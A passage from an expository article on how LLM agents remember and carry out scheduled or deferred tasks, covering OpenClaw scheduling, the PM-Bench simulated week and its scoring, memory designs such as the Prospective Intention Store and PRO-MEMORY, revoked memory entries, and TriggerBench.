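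Cron expressions can also run jobs at times their author didn't intend. OpenClaw gives the example of a job meant to run at 9 a.m. on the 15th only if the 15th is a Monday. The obvious expression runs it on every 15th and every Monday, about five or six times a month. If an agent wrote that expression, the user would get false alarms even though the scheduler was working correctly.

The August release notes list separate fixes for duplicate wake-ups and runs, repeated delivery attempts, and completed work that ran again. Some repeats are by design. If a condition watcher starts a job and the required delivery fails, the watcher stays active and can run the whole job again at a later check. Repeating the job is reasonable if it writes a summary, but an agent that sends invoices needs to check whether it has already sent the same invoice.

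### When nobody needs the job any more

A one-off job normally deletes itself after it succeeds, but a recurring job keeps running until it is stopped. OpenClaw disables a recurring job after ten failed runs in a row and tells the user how to turn it back on. Until a fix in August, users who had turned off heartbeats didn't get this message. A run that fails only to deliver its result doesn't count towards the ten, so a job can keep running even if its results never reach anyone.

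None of this stops a job that still runs but is no longer needed. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent may drop a goal when the reason for it no longer holds, but the scheduler checks only whether the job ran and delivered its result. If a user schedules a weekly reminder to follow up with the manager and then leaves the project, the scheduler counts every later reminder as a success. OpenClaw lets an agent remove its own scheduled job, but the agent has to notice that the job is no longer needed, and an isolated run may have no record of the conversation in which the user mentioned leaving.

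Jobs can remain after the people who created them leave. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* tells administrators to list all jobs before an upgrade and note any whose owner has left.

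## A simulated week of errands (PM-Bench)

A scheduler or a heartbeat can start an agent, but the agent still has to recognise what is due. PM-Bench, which Genglin Liu and Saadia Gabriel published in July 2026, tests this with a simulated week in which an agent must carry out 81 errands while doing other things. Without any memory aid, eight language models did only about 55% of the errands on time, even though every instruction was still in their context windows.

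### The board game behind the benchmark

Liu and Gabriel modelled PM-Bench on Virtual Week, a computer game that psychologists use to test prospective memory in people. The player rolls a die to move around a board, and each circuit is one day from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. In the version used in *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*, players had ten tasks a day, six that recurred daily and four specific to that day. When players thought a task was due, they pressed a button and picked it from a list. The tasks in a children's version described in *Prospective memory in the developmental age* included taking antibiotics at breakfast and dinner and using an asthma inhaler at 11 a.m. and 9 p.m.

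The game keeps players busy between tasks. Some squares bring up a card about an activity, and the player chooses one of three actions. At breakfast, for example, the player chooses what to eat. *Prospective memory impairments in heavy social drinkers* explains that making a choice ensures the player has read the card. The game measures people fairly consistently, with reliability estimates of 0.81 to 0.90 (1 would be perfect) in the studies that *Prospective memory and chronic heart failure* cites.

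PM-Bench replaces the board with 80 short scenes spread over seven days and keeps the three choices. Virtual Week can show the time in the middle of the board, but in PM-Bench the clock is one of 11 information channels that the agent sees only on request. The others include email, a calendar, a bank balance, the status of a shipment and a portal for appointments. Some channels list what is new, while others show only the current status, so an agent that checks the laundry too early learns only that it is still in progress.

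Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) reran the same week in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* and counted the errands by type of trigger. Of the 83 errands, 42 are triggered by the text of a scene, 26 by the clock, and 15 by one of the other ten channels. The agent gets most errands in a plan on the morning of the same day, but seven come in a note on an earlier day.

Eleven later messages change the plans. Six move an errand to another time, three change what triggers an errand, and two cancel one, which leaves 81 errands to score. In one example, the morning plan tells the agent to pick up a replacement filter when the hardware counter clears, but a later message tells it to wait for a follow-up text instead, so it should no longer go when the counter clears.

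### One step at breakfast

One scene reads, "Breakfast comes together while you're already thinking two steps ahead." The agent then does the following:

1. It can query any of the channels, as often as it likes.
2. It chooses how to spend the moment: pour coffee, open a note or check the window. This choice doesn't affect the score.
3. It selects any errands it wants to do now from a menu. The menu includes taking the antibiotic at breakfast, finishing an intake form, grabbing the grocery bag, picking up a hold and cleaning the mug in the sink.

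Only the antibiotic is due. The intake form is a real errand, but it has to wait until the portal posts the form. The other items are either errands for later or decoys, which nobody asked the agent to do. The right answer is any of the three activities, plus the antibiotic and nothing else.

The menu makes the test easier than an assistant's real work because it lists the day's open errands at every step. The agent doesn't have to remember that the intake form exists, only what to wait for before handling it. An office agent that receives the manager's approval by email on Thursday gets no such list.

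Before using the simulated week, Liu and Gabriel checked that a program could complete every errand on time if it queried every channel it needed. The misses therefore reflect the agents' behaviour, not an impossible task.

### Nothing is ever cleared

PM-Bench never resets the context. Zhang and colleagues note that its software doesn't limit the length of the prompt, and the week is short enough that it hardly needs a limit. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, estimate that DeepSeek-Chat read about 820,000 tokens over the week. That averages roughly 10,000 tokens per call over at least 80 calls, a small fraction of a 200,000-token window. The prompt can still grow long if an agent gets stuck, as in two of Zhang and colleagues' runs, where Qwen3.6-35B queried a channel several hundred times in a single step.

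So the first three links between Monday and Thursday hold automatically, because the instruction is in the text, stays there, and is given to the model again at every step. PM-Bench mainly tests the fourth link, recognising that an errand is due. It also tests part of the last link, because the agent has to drop cancelled errands. It can't test whether an agent repeats a finished errand, since finished errands disappear from the menu.

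An agent could therefore get a perfect score on PM-Bench and still forget everything at its first compaction. But none of the baseline's failures can be due to a bad summary.

### How the scoring works

The due set is the set of errands whose triggers hold at a given step, after any changes and cancellations. The scorer compares it with the set the agent selected. It counts the correct selections, the wrong ones (selected but not due) and the missing ones (due but not selected), adds these up over the week, and calculates:

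Set-F1 = (2 × correct) / (2 × correct + wrong + missing)

Suppose three errands are due at once: sending a budget note, responding to a rescheduled call and checking in with a manager. If the agent selects two of them and nothing else, it scores 4 / (4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8 for that step. If it selects one of them and a decoy, it scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. It scores 0 if it selects nothing, but selecting as much as possible at every step would lead to many wrong actions over the week.

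The same formula gives the score for a week. When Bei and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a memory system, it did 35 errands on time, missed 46 and made 18 wrong selections. Its Set-F1 was 70 / (70 + 18 + 46), or 52%.

Set-F1 penalizes doing an errand late more than never doing it. If the agent takes the antibiotic one step after breakfast, Set-F1 counts it as missing at breakfast and wrong at the next step, even though most users would prefer a late antibiotic to none. A separate count records the errand as late rather than missed.

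### Eight setups, eight models

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight setups. The baseline was a single agent with no aid. The other setups worked as follows:

- A to-do ledger is a list of up to five errands, with their triggers and status, that the agent rewrites in every reply.
- An optional heartbeat is a regular nudge that the agent can switch on, every 30 or 60 simulated minutes. It suggests channels to check but doesn't reveal what is due.
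- A forced heartbeat gives the same nudge but is on from the start of every day.
- In the setup with several agents, three helpers watch for events, hidden information and changed plans. The software runs every query that any of them suggests, and a coordinator makes the final choice.
- Two voting setups reuse the helpers' results but replace the coordinator with a majority or unanimous vote.

The table gives the mean Set-F1 and the totals for all eight models, which had 648 errands between them. The on-time counts are calculated from the published scores and may be off by one.

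| Setup | Mean Set-F1 | Errands done on time | Wrong selections | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.0% | 358 | 199 | 106 |
| To-do ledger | 62.8% | 358 | 134 | 118 |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 398 | 178 | 130 |
| Forced heartbeat, 60 minutes | 56.6% | 378 | 422 | 172 |
| Forced heartbeat, 30 minutes | 57.8% | 394 | 489 | 203 |
| Several agents | 45.2% | 274 | 273 | 1,661 |
| Majority vote | 37.2% | 309 | 655 | 1,661 |
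| Unanimous vote | 35.3% | 229 | 279 | 1,661 |

The 65.1% is the average score of all eight models with the optional heartbeat, although Liu and Gabriel's abstract attributes it to a GPT-5.4 agent. Some models scored higher. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that setup, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% with no aid.

| Model | Baseline | To-do ledger | Optional heartbeat | Forced heartbeat, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
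| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 73.5% | 79.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.9% | 74.8% | 76.6% | 71.0% |
| Mistral Large | 75.3% | 66.7% | 73.7% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.4% | 72.5% | 68.1% | 63.4% |
| Mistral Small | 52.6% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.4% | 51.7% | 48.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.1% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.0% | 47.8% | 71.9% | 39.8% |

The optional heartbeat's lead comes almost entirely from Qwen3-8B, whose score rose by 30 points. Without that model, the ledger would have the highest average at 65.0%, followed by the optional heartbeat at 64.1% and the baseline at 62.6%.

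Each model also ran only once in each setup. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same week four times with the same model and setup, the scores had a standard deviation of one to six points. The order of the top three setups therefore means little. The drop with several agents is more convincing, because seven of the eight models scored more than 13 points lower than in the baseline.

### Why more reminders can lower the score

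With the forced 30-minute heartbeat, the models did about 36 more errands on time than in the baseline but also made 290 more wrong selections, or about eight for every extra errand. At the baseline's level, one more correct selection offsets only about 2.4 wrong ones, so the score fell. With the ledger, the models did no more errands on time, and the score rose only because they made 65 fewer wrong selections.

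The test's design suggests why the nudges led to so many wrong selections, though the totals don't show the cause. On average, about 80 simulated minutes pass between steps, so a nudge probably came before most steps, whether or not anything was due. The menu always offered something plausible to do, and the agents' instructions included the line "If you are unsure, you may still act". The agents could have checked first, but even with the 30-minute heartbeat they made only about 25 queries each all week.

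Zhang and colleagues tried a more specific reminder. Before each decision, a separate call to the same model named the errands it judged to be due. With Qwen3-235B, this raised the number of queries from 28 to 62 a week and cut missed errands from 42% to 25%. But 28% of the announcements were wrong, and the agent generally followed those too. The reminders had announced 17.5 of its roughly 21 wrong selections a week. The agent's Set-F1 was 71% with the reminders, compared with 67% without them.

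Simply showing the agent a list of its errands and their triggers worked better, at 77%. A separate model call compiled this list from the same text the agent saw. The agent's own five-item ledger reached only 71%. With the list, false alarms fell from about eight a week to one, probably because an agent that can see that the intake form depends on the portal has less reason to select the form at breakfast. But the list didn't make the agent look for hidden information, and the agent still missed all 15 errands that depended on channels other than the clock.

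The researchers also had the software block any selection that the separate call hadn't judged to be due. With Qwen3.6-35B, the software blocked about 22 selections a week, 17 of which were correct, and the score fell to 55%, below the 63% the agent scored alone. The software relied on a model's judgement of whether a piece of text was a trigger. Blocking deletions until a user approves them is much safer, because the software only has to check whether the approval exists.

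Assistants such as OpenClaw may still need heartbeats. In PM-Bench the next step comes anyway, so a heartbeat is only an extra prompt, but in a product it may be the only thing that starts the agent. The results suggest that a heartbeat should remind the agent what each errand is waiting for, as well as prompt it to look around.

### Which errands the agents missed

The models did fairly well when an errand's trigger was in the current scene, and much worse otherwise. The table gives the share of errands done on time. The last two rows overlap with the first three.

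| Type of errand | Baseline | To-do ledger | Optional heartbeat | Forced heartbeat, 30 minutes | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the scene | 79% | 80% | 84% | 77% | 45% |
| Trigger on the clock | 46% | 45% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Trigger on another channel | 3% | 2% | 10% | 16% | 5% |
| Set on an earlier day | 45% | 38% | 50% | 36% | 11% |
| Changed after it was set | 38% | 42% | 44% | 47% | 21% |

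Errands triggered through channels other than the clock were by far the hardest. In the baseline, the eight models together did 4 of 120 on time, and no live setup got past 16%. In GPT-5.4's baseline run, one errand became due because of an update about a library hold. The update was visible only on the library channel, which the agent never queried, and the agent selected nothing.

More queries alone didn't solve this. The setup with several agents made about 208 queries per week but did only 6 of the 120 channel errands on time. It also did far fewer of the errands whose triggers were plainly visible, so the agents had trouble making the right selection from what they knew.

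Errands from an earlier day failed in a different way. At another step in GPT-5.4's baseline run, one was due alongside errands that were obvious from the scene, and the agent did only the obvious ones. With seven errands of this kind and eight models, there were only 56 chances, and the baseline and the optional heartbeat differ by just three errands, which could be chance. The ledger's lower score could also be chance, but its five-item limit may have contributed, because the agent had to keep the most urgent items and an errand for Thursday is rarely urgent on Monday.

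Agents sometimes failed to do errands that had changed, even after looking up what they needed. In one case, a message moved a one-off errand to 11:00, when Qwen3-32B was also due to take a routine dose of medication. With the 30-minute heartbeat on, it checked the clock and took the medication but didn't do the errand.

An agent can also keep acting on a commitment that has ended. Bei and colleagues describe a call to an insurance desk that was planned for a set time and later cancelled. Two memory systems, A-Mem and T-Mem, retrieved the errand when related topics came up, and the agent proposed the call too early. After the cancellation, the agent using A-Mem proposed it again. These systems retrieve stored text that resembles the current scene, but that resemblance doesn't reliably show whether an errand is due or still wanted.

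### Newer scores

Later studies have used the same week to test other memory aids, including systems that store each errand as a record with a condition and a status. The table shows each model's Set-F1 without an aid and with the best aid in the study.

| Model | Study | Alone | With the best aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | Zhao and Wu, September 2026 | 67.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Zhang and colleagues, September 2026 | 67% | 77% |
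| Qwen3.6-35B | Zhang and colleagues, September 2026 | 63% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bei and colleagues, November 2026 | 52.2% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Bei and colleagues, November 2026 | 45.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | Bei and colleagues, November 2026 | 47.8% | 70.1% |

Zhao and Wu compare their 82.9% with the published average of 65.1% for eight other models. The 67.7% that DeepSeek-Chat scored on its own is a fairer comparison, and the 15-point gain is still large.

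Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Without help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Llama 3.3 70B had done in Liu and Gabriel's test, which is surprising because Llama is older and much weaker. Bei and colleagues had switched off extended reasoning, which may explain part of the gap. Most models in both tests now have stronger successors, so these scores may well underestimate what current agents can do without help.

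A single fixed week also makes it easy to fit a system to the test. Zhang and colleagues wrote a list of keywords, with this week's wording in view, to decide which scenes might change the agent's errands. In *When Should Agents Check External State?*, Di, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using Liu and Gabriel's generator to make new weeks. They developed their system on 20 weeks and tested it on 30 others, where Qwen3-14B averaged 88.5% with the system. Without it, the same model had scored 43.1% on the original week.

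The system uses the language model mainly to turn instructions into structured entries. Ordinary code matches these to the menu, and a small trained model selects which channels to check. In a test with Llama-3-8B, this cut queries from 195 to 89 a week while Set-F1 stayed at about 82%. An agent can therefore learn to check selectively, at least when the new weeks come from the same generator as the training weeks. A real inbox would contain triggers that the generator had never produced.

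## Storing intentions as records with a condition and a status

In *PM-Bench*, Liu and Gabriel (2026) found that a to-do ledger helped agents only slightly when the model had to update it. The Prospective Intention Store, which Zhao and Wu published in September 2026, uses similar records, but ordinary code maintains them. The language model turns the user's words into records and answers narrow questions, such as whether a new message changes one of them.

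### One errand from instruction to completion

Each intention in the store has a trigger (φ), an action (α) and a status (σ), which is pending, done or cancelled. At any step, the actions that are due are:

due now = {α : σ = pending, and the evidence satisfies φ}

The evidence is everything the agent can see at that point, including replies from any information channels it has queried. Four operations (Form, Revise, Filter and Decide) update the records and determine what is due.

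Suppose a user writes in the morning, "Finish the intake form when the appointment portal posts it." At noon the user adds, "They're correcting the form, so wait for the new version." The store would handle this roughly as follows:

1. Form looks for commitments in new text. The model finds the morning's sentence and fills in the trigger and the action, and code saves the record as pending.
2. Revise compares later messages with the pending records. The software shortlists records that a message might affect, and the model returns only the changes: a new trigger, a new action or a cancellation. Here it returns a new trigger, and code writes it into the record.
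3. Filter uses fixed rules to leave out records that can't be due, for example because they are finished or belong to another day. It keeps the intake form on the list because the agent hasn't checked the portal yet.
4. Decide begins by asking the model whether any listed errand requires a look at a channel. The agent queries the portal and finds the corrected form. The model then selects the action, and code marks the record as done.

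| Moment | Trigger | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the morning message | The portal posts the form | Finish the form | Pending |
| After the noon message | The portal posts the corrected form | Finish the form | Pending |
| After the agent acts | The portal posts the corrected form | Finish the form | Done |

If the portal still shows the old form, the record stays pending and the agent can look again at a later step.

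The model can still make mistakes. If it overlooks the morning's sentence, it creates no record, and if it overlooks the noon message, the agent will fill in the wrong form. Code compares clock times, but the model has to judge every other kind of trigger, including whether "fine by me" is an approval. Once the status is done or cancelled, though, Filter will always leave the errand out, however the model interprets later messages. A ledger that the model rewrites in every reply can't guarantee this. The separate operations also make failures easier to trace, because a developer can see whether the record was missing, wrong or not selected.

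### How much the store helps

Zhao and Wu tested the store with four models on PM-Bench's simulated week, without training the models further. Each arrow in the table goes from a model's result without the store to its result with it. The counts are calculated from published percentages.

| Model | Set-F1 | Changed errands missed, out of 9 | Errands from an earlier day missed, out of 7 | False alarms in the week |
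|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7% → 82.9% | 5 → 2 | 4 → 0 | 5 → 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4% → 70.1% | 8 → 3 | 6 → 2 | 15 → 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8% → 57.2% | 5 → 5 | 7 → 4 | 48 → 38 |
| Gemma-E2B | 4.2% → 66.2% | 9 → 7 | 6 → 2 | 11 → 12 |

With DeepSeek-Chat, the published miss rate for errands from an earlier day fell from 57.1% to 0%, but there were only seven such errands, so this is a drop from four misses to none. The nine changed errands are apparently the six that moved to another time and the three whose trigger changed. An agent can't miss a cancelled errand, so the miss rate doesn't show how well cancellation works.

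The store mainly helps agents do more of their errands. It doesn't reliably reduce false alarms, which rose slightly with DeepSeek-Chat and doubled with Qwen3.5-4B.

With the store, DeepSeek-Chat scored only about four points above the best single-model score in Liu and Gabriel's test, GPT-5.4's 79.1% with an optional heartbeat. Scores on this week vary enough between runs that the lead could be luck, but DeepSeek-Chat's gain over its own score is harder to attribute to chance. Qwen3-8B did worse with the store than with the optional heartbeat, where it scored 71.9%, although that score came from a single, rather surprising run.

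Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a user's own device, improved most. Zhao and Wu chose it as an extreme case because it handles long prompts poorly. Without the store it could hardly do the task, so the 62-point gain probably shows that it can answer short, specific questions about a week even though it can't handle the whole week at once. It still missed seven of the nine changed errands. Noticing that a message changes an earlier request is one of the jobs the store leaves to the model.

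The store also makes the agent slower. DeepSeek-Chat took 16.4 minutes to complete the week with the store and 1.3 minutes without it, and read about 2.1 million tokens instead of 0.8 million. The token count leaves out the separate calls that judge triggers and changes, so the actual total is higher. Two established memory systems, A-Mem and Letta, took longer and read about 8 million tokens each, yet both scored below 55%.

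Zhao and Wu haven't yet tested the four operations separately, so it isn't clear which of them produces the gain. The step where the agent considers whether to check a channel could account for a lot of it, since the errands agents usually missed depended on channels other than the clock.

### An objective instead of a fixed action

If a record specifies an action in advance, that action may no longer be suitable when its trigger arrives. For example, a user might ask on Monday for the quarterly report to go to the client after approval, and the agent might record "email the report." By Thursday, the client may have asked for it in a shared folder. PRO-MEMORY (Bei et al., November 2026) stores the objective instead and leaves the choice of action until the trigger arrives.

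Each of its records contains the objective, an optional condition, whether the objective applies once or repeatedly, and links to the messages that support it. To create a record, the model must cite a message that has just arrived. It must not infer an objective merely because an action is on the menu, and it leaves the condition blank if the user didn't state one.

When an errand changes, the Prospective Intention Store replaces the old trigger with the new one, while PRO-MEMORY keeps the original record and links the later message to it. If the model misreads the change, the original instruction is still there. But the model has to read both messages and work out which one applies whenever it considers the errand.

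At each step, the model selects up to eight pending objectives to examine. For each one, it reads the linked messages and compares them with what is happening now. It can then decide to act, look something up or wait, or conclude that the objective has already been met or that the user has withdrawn it. After the call to the insurance desk was cancelled, PRO-MEMORY dropped it and did nothing at the original time.

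PRO-MEMORY doesn't count the newest message as history, so it won't immediately act on an objective that the message created, though the agent can still respond to the message directly. OpenClaw had a similar safeguard for the follow-ups it used to infer from conversations. According to OpenClaw, a follow-up could fall due no sooner than one heartbeat after the agent saved it, which kept the agent from immediately repeating what the user had just said.

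PRO-MEMORY retires a one-off objective only when the interface records that the action went out, not when the agent decides to act. An action the agent has chosen may have to wait, because the agent may have other actions to take and the interface may limit how many it can issue at once. PRO-MEMORY gives the agent's own proposals priority, adds those from memory if there is room, and has the model review the selection. The review can hold an action back but can't add a new one. If the agent chose to send the report but had no room for the action, the report stays pending.

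An action may still fail after the agent issues it. OpenClaw's old follow-up records allowed for this with the status "sent", which doesn't imply that the matter is settled. The other statuses were "pending", "dismissed", "snoozed" and "expired". The Prospective Intention Store has no status for the situations that "snoozed" and "expired" cover.

### PRO-MEMORY's results

The table shows how two Claude models did on PM-Bench's 81 errands. The counts are again calculated from published rates, and each row omits the few errands that were late.

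| Model and memory | Set-F1 | On time | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, none | 52.2% | 35 | 46 | 18 |
| Sonnet 4.5, simple retrieval | 66.2% | 49 | 31 | 17 |
| Sonnet 4.5, reminder agent | 72.7% | 52 | 26 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.5, PRO-MEMORY | 76.0% | 57 | 20 | 8 |
| Haiku 4.5, none | 45.6% | 39 | 37 | 46 |
| Haiku 4.5, simple retrieval | 47.9% | 46 | 30 | 60 |
| Haiku 4.5, reminder agent | 64.8% | 46 | 33 | 13 |
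| Haiku 4.5, PRO-MEMORY | 73.2% | 52 | 26 | 6 |

Simple retrieval stores past messages and fetches those most similar to the current situation. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a reminder agent, a second model that runs beside the working agent. At fixed intervals, the second model saves new facts and the results of past attempts, and deletes outdated entries. It then sends the working agent a short reminder or sends nothing.

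Wu and colleagues designed their reminder agent for long tasks such as command-line work, and its entries have no separate field for a trigger. Yet with Sonnet 4.5 it came within about three points of PRO-MEMORY and cut false alarms by just as much. A second look at the situation, with the option of saying nothing, may therefore matter as much as the exact form of the record. However, the reminder agent used 28% more tokens than PRO-MEMORY with Sonnet 4.5 and 91% more with Haiku 4.5.

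In the Claude runs, PRO-MEMORY also had an add-on that the other systems lacked. After each simulated day, the add-on received the evaluator's feedback on the agent's decisions and chose general checks for the following days, such as looking again at the evidence for a trigger. In Bei and colleagues' repeated runs on three models, PRO-MEMORY led its strongest rival by an average of 3.9 points with the add-on and 1.9 points without it. On GLM-4.7, where PRO-MEMORY ran without the add-on, the reminder agent scored slightly higher, 72.2% to 70.7%. PRO-MEMORY is clearly much better than no memory, but its lead over the reminder agent on PM-Bench is small.

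To find out which parts mattered, the researchers disabled them one at a time:

- When PRO-MEMORY discarded all pending objectives at every new event, Set-F1 fell by 2.2 points with Sonnet 4.5 and 1.9 with Haiku 4.5.
- When it read the most recent messages instead of the ones linked to each objective, Haiku 4.5 lost 8.5 points and made more than twice as many false alarms.
- When it didn't retire one-off objectives after acting on them, both models made more false alarms.

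PRO-MEMORY loses surprisingly little when it discards its pending objectives. Sonnet 4.5 would still have scored about 74%, compared with 52% without memory. This is probably because PM-Bench keeps the full history in the context window and lists the day's open errands in the menu. If so, most of PRO-MEMORY's gain must come from how it examines evidence and reviews actions. Because of its design, PM-Bench also can't show how much either kind of store would help after a reset.

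The effect of retirement is also odd. PM-Bench removes finished errands from the menu, so the extra false alarms must have been other items. Perhaps a still-pending objective made a similar-looking item seem justified, which is a risk when the record doesn't name a specific action.

A fixed menu gives PRO-MEMORY little chance to benefit from choosing its action late. Bei and colleagues therefore also used ProactiveBench, in which an agent watches people writing or coding and may offer any kind of help. A small language model plays the user, accepting or rejecting each offer and judging each decision to stay silent. Based on these judgments, Sonnet 4.5's F1 score rose from 17% without memory to 74% with PRO-MEMORY.

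The share of correct decisions rose only from 67% to 68%. The published rates imply that, over 233 events, the agent without memory made 24 offers and the judge accepted eight. With PRO-MEMORY, it made 171 and the judge accepted 104. The agent became far more helpful, but it also made 67 unwanted offers instead of 16, so a user who dislikes interruptions might well prefer the version without memory.

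### Why retrieval helped some models and hurt others

Zhao and Wu found that ordinary retrieval lowered DeepSeek-Chat's score by 21 points, while Bei and colleagues found that it raised Sonnet 4.5's by 14. Both studies used the same simulated week and scoring. The results look less contradictory when the models are listed by their score without memory.

| Model | Study | No memory | Simple retrieval |
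|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | Zhao and Wu | 67.7% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Zhao and Wu | 57.4% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bei and colleagues | 52.2% | 66.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Bei and colleagues | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o | Bei and colleagues | 47.8% | 52.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Bei and colleagues | 45.6% | 47.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | Bei and colleagues | 42.2% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Zhao and Wu | 39.8% | 41.5% |
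| Gemma-E2B | Zhao and Wu | 4.2% | 6.6% |

Retrieval lowered the scores of the two models that did best without it and raised all the others. A model that can already follow the week from its history has less to gain from retrieved messages, and they can mislead it. DeepSeek-Chat's false alarms rose from 5 to 46 with retrieval. Sonnet 4.5, which missed more than half its errands without retrieval, did 14 more on time with it and raised no additional false alarms.

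This is only a pattern across nine models. Some of the smaller gains could be chance, and the two teams may have built their retrieval differently. But that difference can't fully explain the pattern, because Zhao and Wu's own results include both gains and losses. A developer would need to test retrieval with the particular model, and again after changing models.

On one point the studies agree. For all nine models, keeping track of pending intentions worked better than simple retrieval, which goes by resemblance to the current scene. (An errand can also be due when nothing in the scene resembles the stored request, as TriggerBench tests.)

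### Cancelled errands and outdated entries

A cue can also prompt people to act on an intention they know is cancelled. In *The role of cue salience in prospective memory commission errors*, Mello, Matos and Albuquerque (2024) told students to press a key whenever certain syllables appeared, then cancelled the instruction before any had. When the syllables later appeared on a coloured background, 13 of 24 students pressed the key at least once, compared with 6 of 26 without the coloured background.

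An agent with a memory store can make a similar mistake if the old entry is still available. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compares append-only memory, which keeps every entry in use, with memory that revokes contradicted entries. Each entry has a key that identifies its subject, such as "preferred airline", and a value, such as the airline's name. When newer evidence gives a different value for the same key, the system can move the old entry to an archive, where ordinary searches won't find it.

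Most of the tests used a fixed program instead of a language model, to isolate the effect of the memory. In one test, the correct tool for a task changed without notice. After the change, the program succeeded 21% of the time with append-only memory, 31% with no memory and 95% with revocation. Outdated memory was therefore worse than none, at least for a program that always follows its memory, though a language model might notice that something was wrong.

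In another test, this time with a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash answered questions about facts that had changed. It got 58.3% right with append-only memory and 89.0% with revocation. Overwriting each old value with the latest one also gave 89.0%. When the new information is stated plainly, as in "the meeting is now on Friday", a developer may not need anything more elaborate than overwriting.

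The revocation rule in the tool test would be too slow for commitments. It withdraws an entry only after several results count against it, which makes sense when one failure might be a fluke. But a user who cancels a planned phone call will probably say so only once, and the agent should remove the commitment immediately.

Marking an entry as revoked doesn't help if the agent still receives it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old rule and its replacement. In one scenario, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new rule didn't. The researchers then asked the systems an ordinary question and passed the search results to an agent, which had to choose an action.

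Two of the systems returned the old rule even though they had marked it as revoked, and ranked it above the new one. One of them, mem0, did so only after the researchers changed a default setting. The agent never received the mark. In 43.1% of 1,620 trials across nine models, agents took the action that only the old rule allowed.

| Protection | Trials with the forbidden action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
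| The prompt tells the agent to disregard superseded rules | 37.2% |
| A check blocks actions that conflict with the current rule | 18.1% |
| Code removes revoked entries before the agent sees them | 0% |

The instruction in the prompt had little effect because the agent couldn't tell which rule had been superseded. This is good evidence for the design of the Prospective Intention Store, where code uses the status field to remove cancelled and finished errands before the model decides anything.

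But the filter works only if the entry has been marked. When the researchers described the rule changes in ordinary prose and left the five systems to notice them, three marked none of the nine old rules. Graphiti marked four, and Zep marked six but didn't pass the marks on to the application. Without a mark, the filter can let a cancelled rule through, just as the Prospective Intention Store would keep an errand pending if Revise missed the cancellation.

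Shen and colleagues also wrote a guard that looks for contradictory entries and withholds the older one, even if neither is marked. When entries had no dates, an early version judged their age by their order in the search results. On one system it withheld the current rule and kept the old one, which raised the rate of forbidden actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both entries and reports the conflict when it can't tell which is older. A stored intention should therefore include the date of each change as well as its current status.

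Overwriting old values avoids this problem but loses information the agent may need later. A user might ask when the intake form was originally due, or the model might have changed the wrong errand and need to restore it. In tests reported in *PACMI* (2026), only 42% of answers about earlier states were correct when a language model rewrote the memory in place. *Memory of Memory* (Qin, 2026) keeps one current value for each key and stores the replaced values as history. This reduced the share of outdated answers to questions about updated knowledge from 19.4% to 10.9%. The same approach would suit commitments, with the agent normally seeing only the current version.

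An errand can become unnecessary without the user cancelling it. A user who has asked the agent to send a client a report may later mention that the client has ended the contract, and say nothing about the report. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of conflict in *STALE*, using 400 scenarios in which a later event makes an earlier memory invalid without explicitly contradicting it. The best model they evaluated got 55.2% of the questions right. The Prospective Intention Store has no field for the reason behind an errand, so the model can't tell from the record whether the end of the contract affects the report. PRO-MEMORY keeps a link to the original request, which helps if the user explained there why the client needed the report.

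## Reminders that nobody asked for (TriggerBench)

An intention store can only hold errands that somebody has described. In 1999 the cellist Yo-Yo Ma left his cello in the trunk of a taxi. Suppose a passenger like him is chatting with an assistant during the ride and mentions that the cello is in the trunk because it didn't fit on the back seat. After half an hour of talking about other things, the passenger writes, "I've arrived." A good assistant would mention the cello, even though the passenger never asked for a reminder.

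Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, built 1,265 tasks of this kind from 488 scenarios. (This is a different Zhang from the one who reran PM-Bench's week.) In PM-Bench a plan or a message assigned every errand explicitly, whereas here the assistant has to work out for itself that an earlier remark now matters. The tasks come in three variants:

- In the plain variant, the passenger says only "I've arrived", and the assistant should mention the cello.
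- In the overloaded variant, the passenger adds a request, such as whether to buy flowers for the cello teacher. The assistant should answer and still mention the cello.
- In the resolved variant, the driver has already reminded the passenger, so the assistant should say nothing about the cello.

The scenarios cover five types of situation, which the researchers call dimensions.

| Dimension | What the user mentions | What happens later | Tasks |
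|---|---|---|---|
| State-tracking | The cello is in the trunk | The user arrives | 324 |
| Temporal grounding | Cell samples must go into a centrifuge in 45 minutes | After 38 minutes, the user heads off to lunch | 286 |
| Logical adherence | No takeout order over $50 for two weeks | The user orders an $85 sushi platter | 399 |
| Attention recovery | The user breaks off a performance review to help a cousin with maths | The cousin understands the problem | 112 |
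| Safe coding | A developer has switched off an administrator check for debugging | The developer asks to release the code | 144 |

Temporal grounding and attention recovery have no resolved variant, because the researchers couldn't write one that sounded natural.

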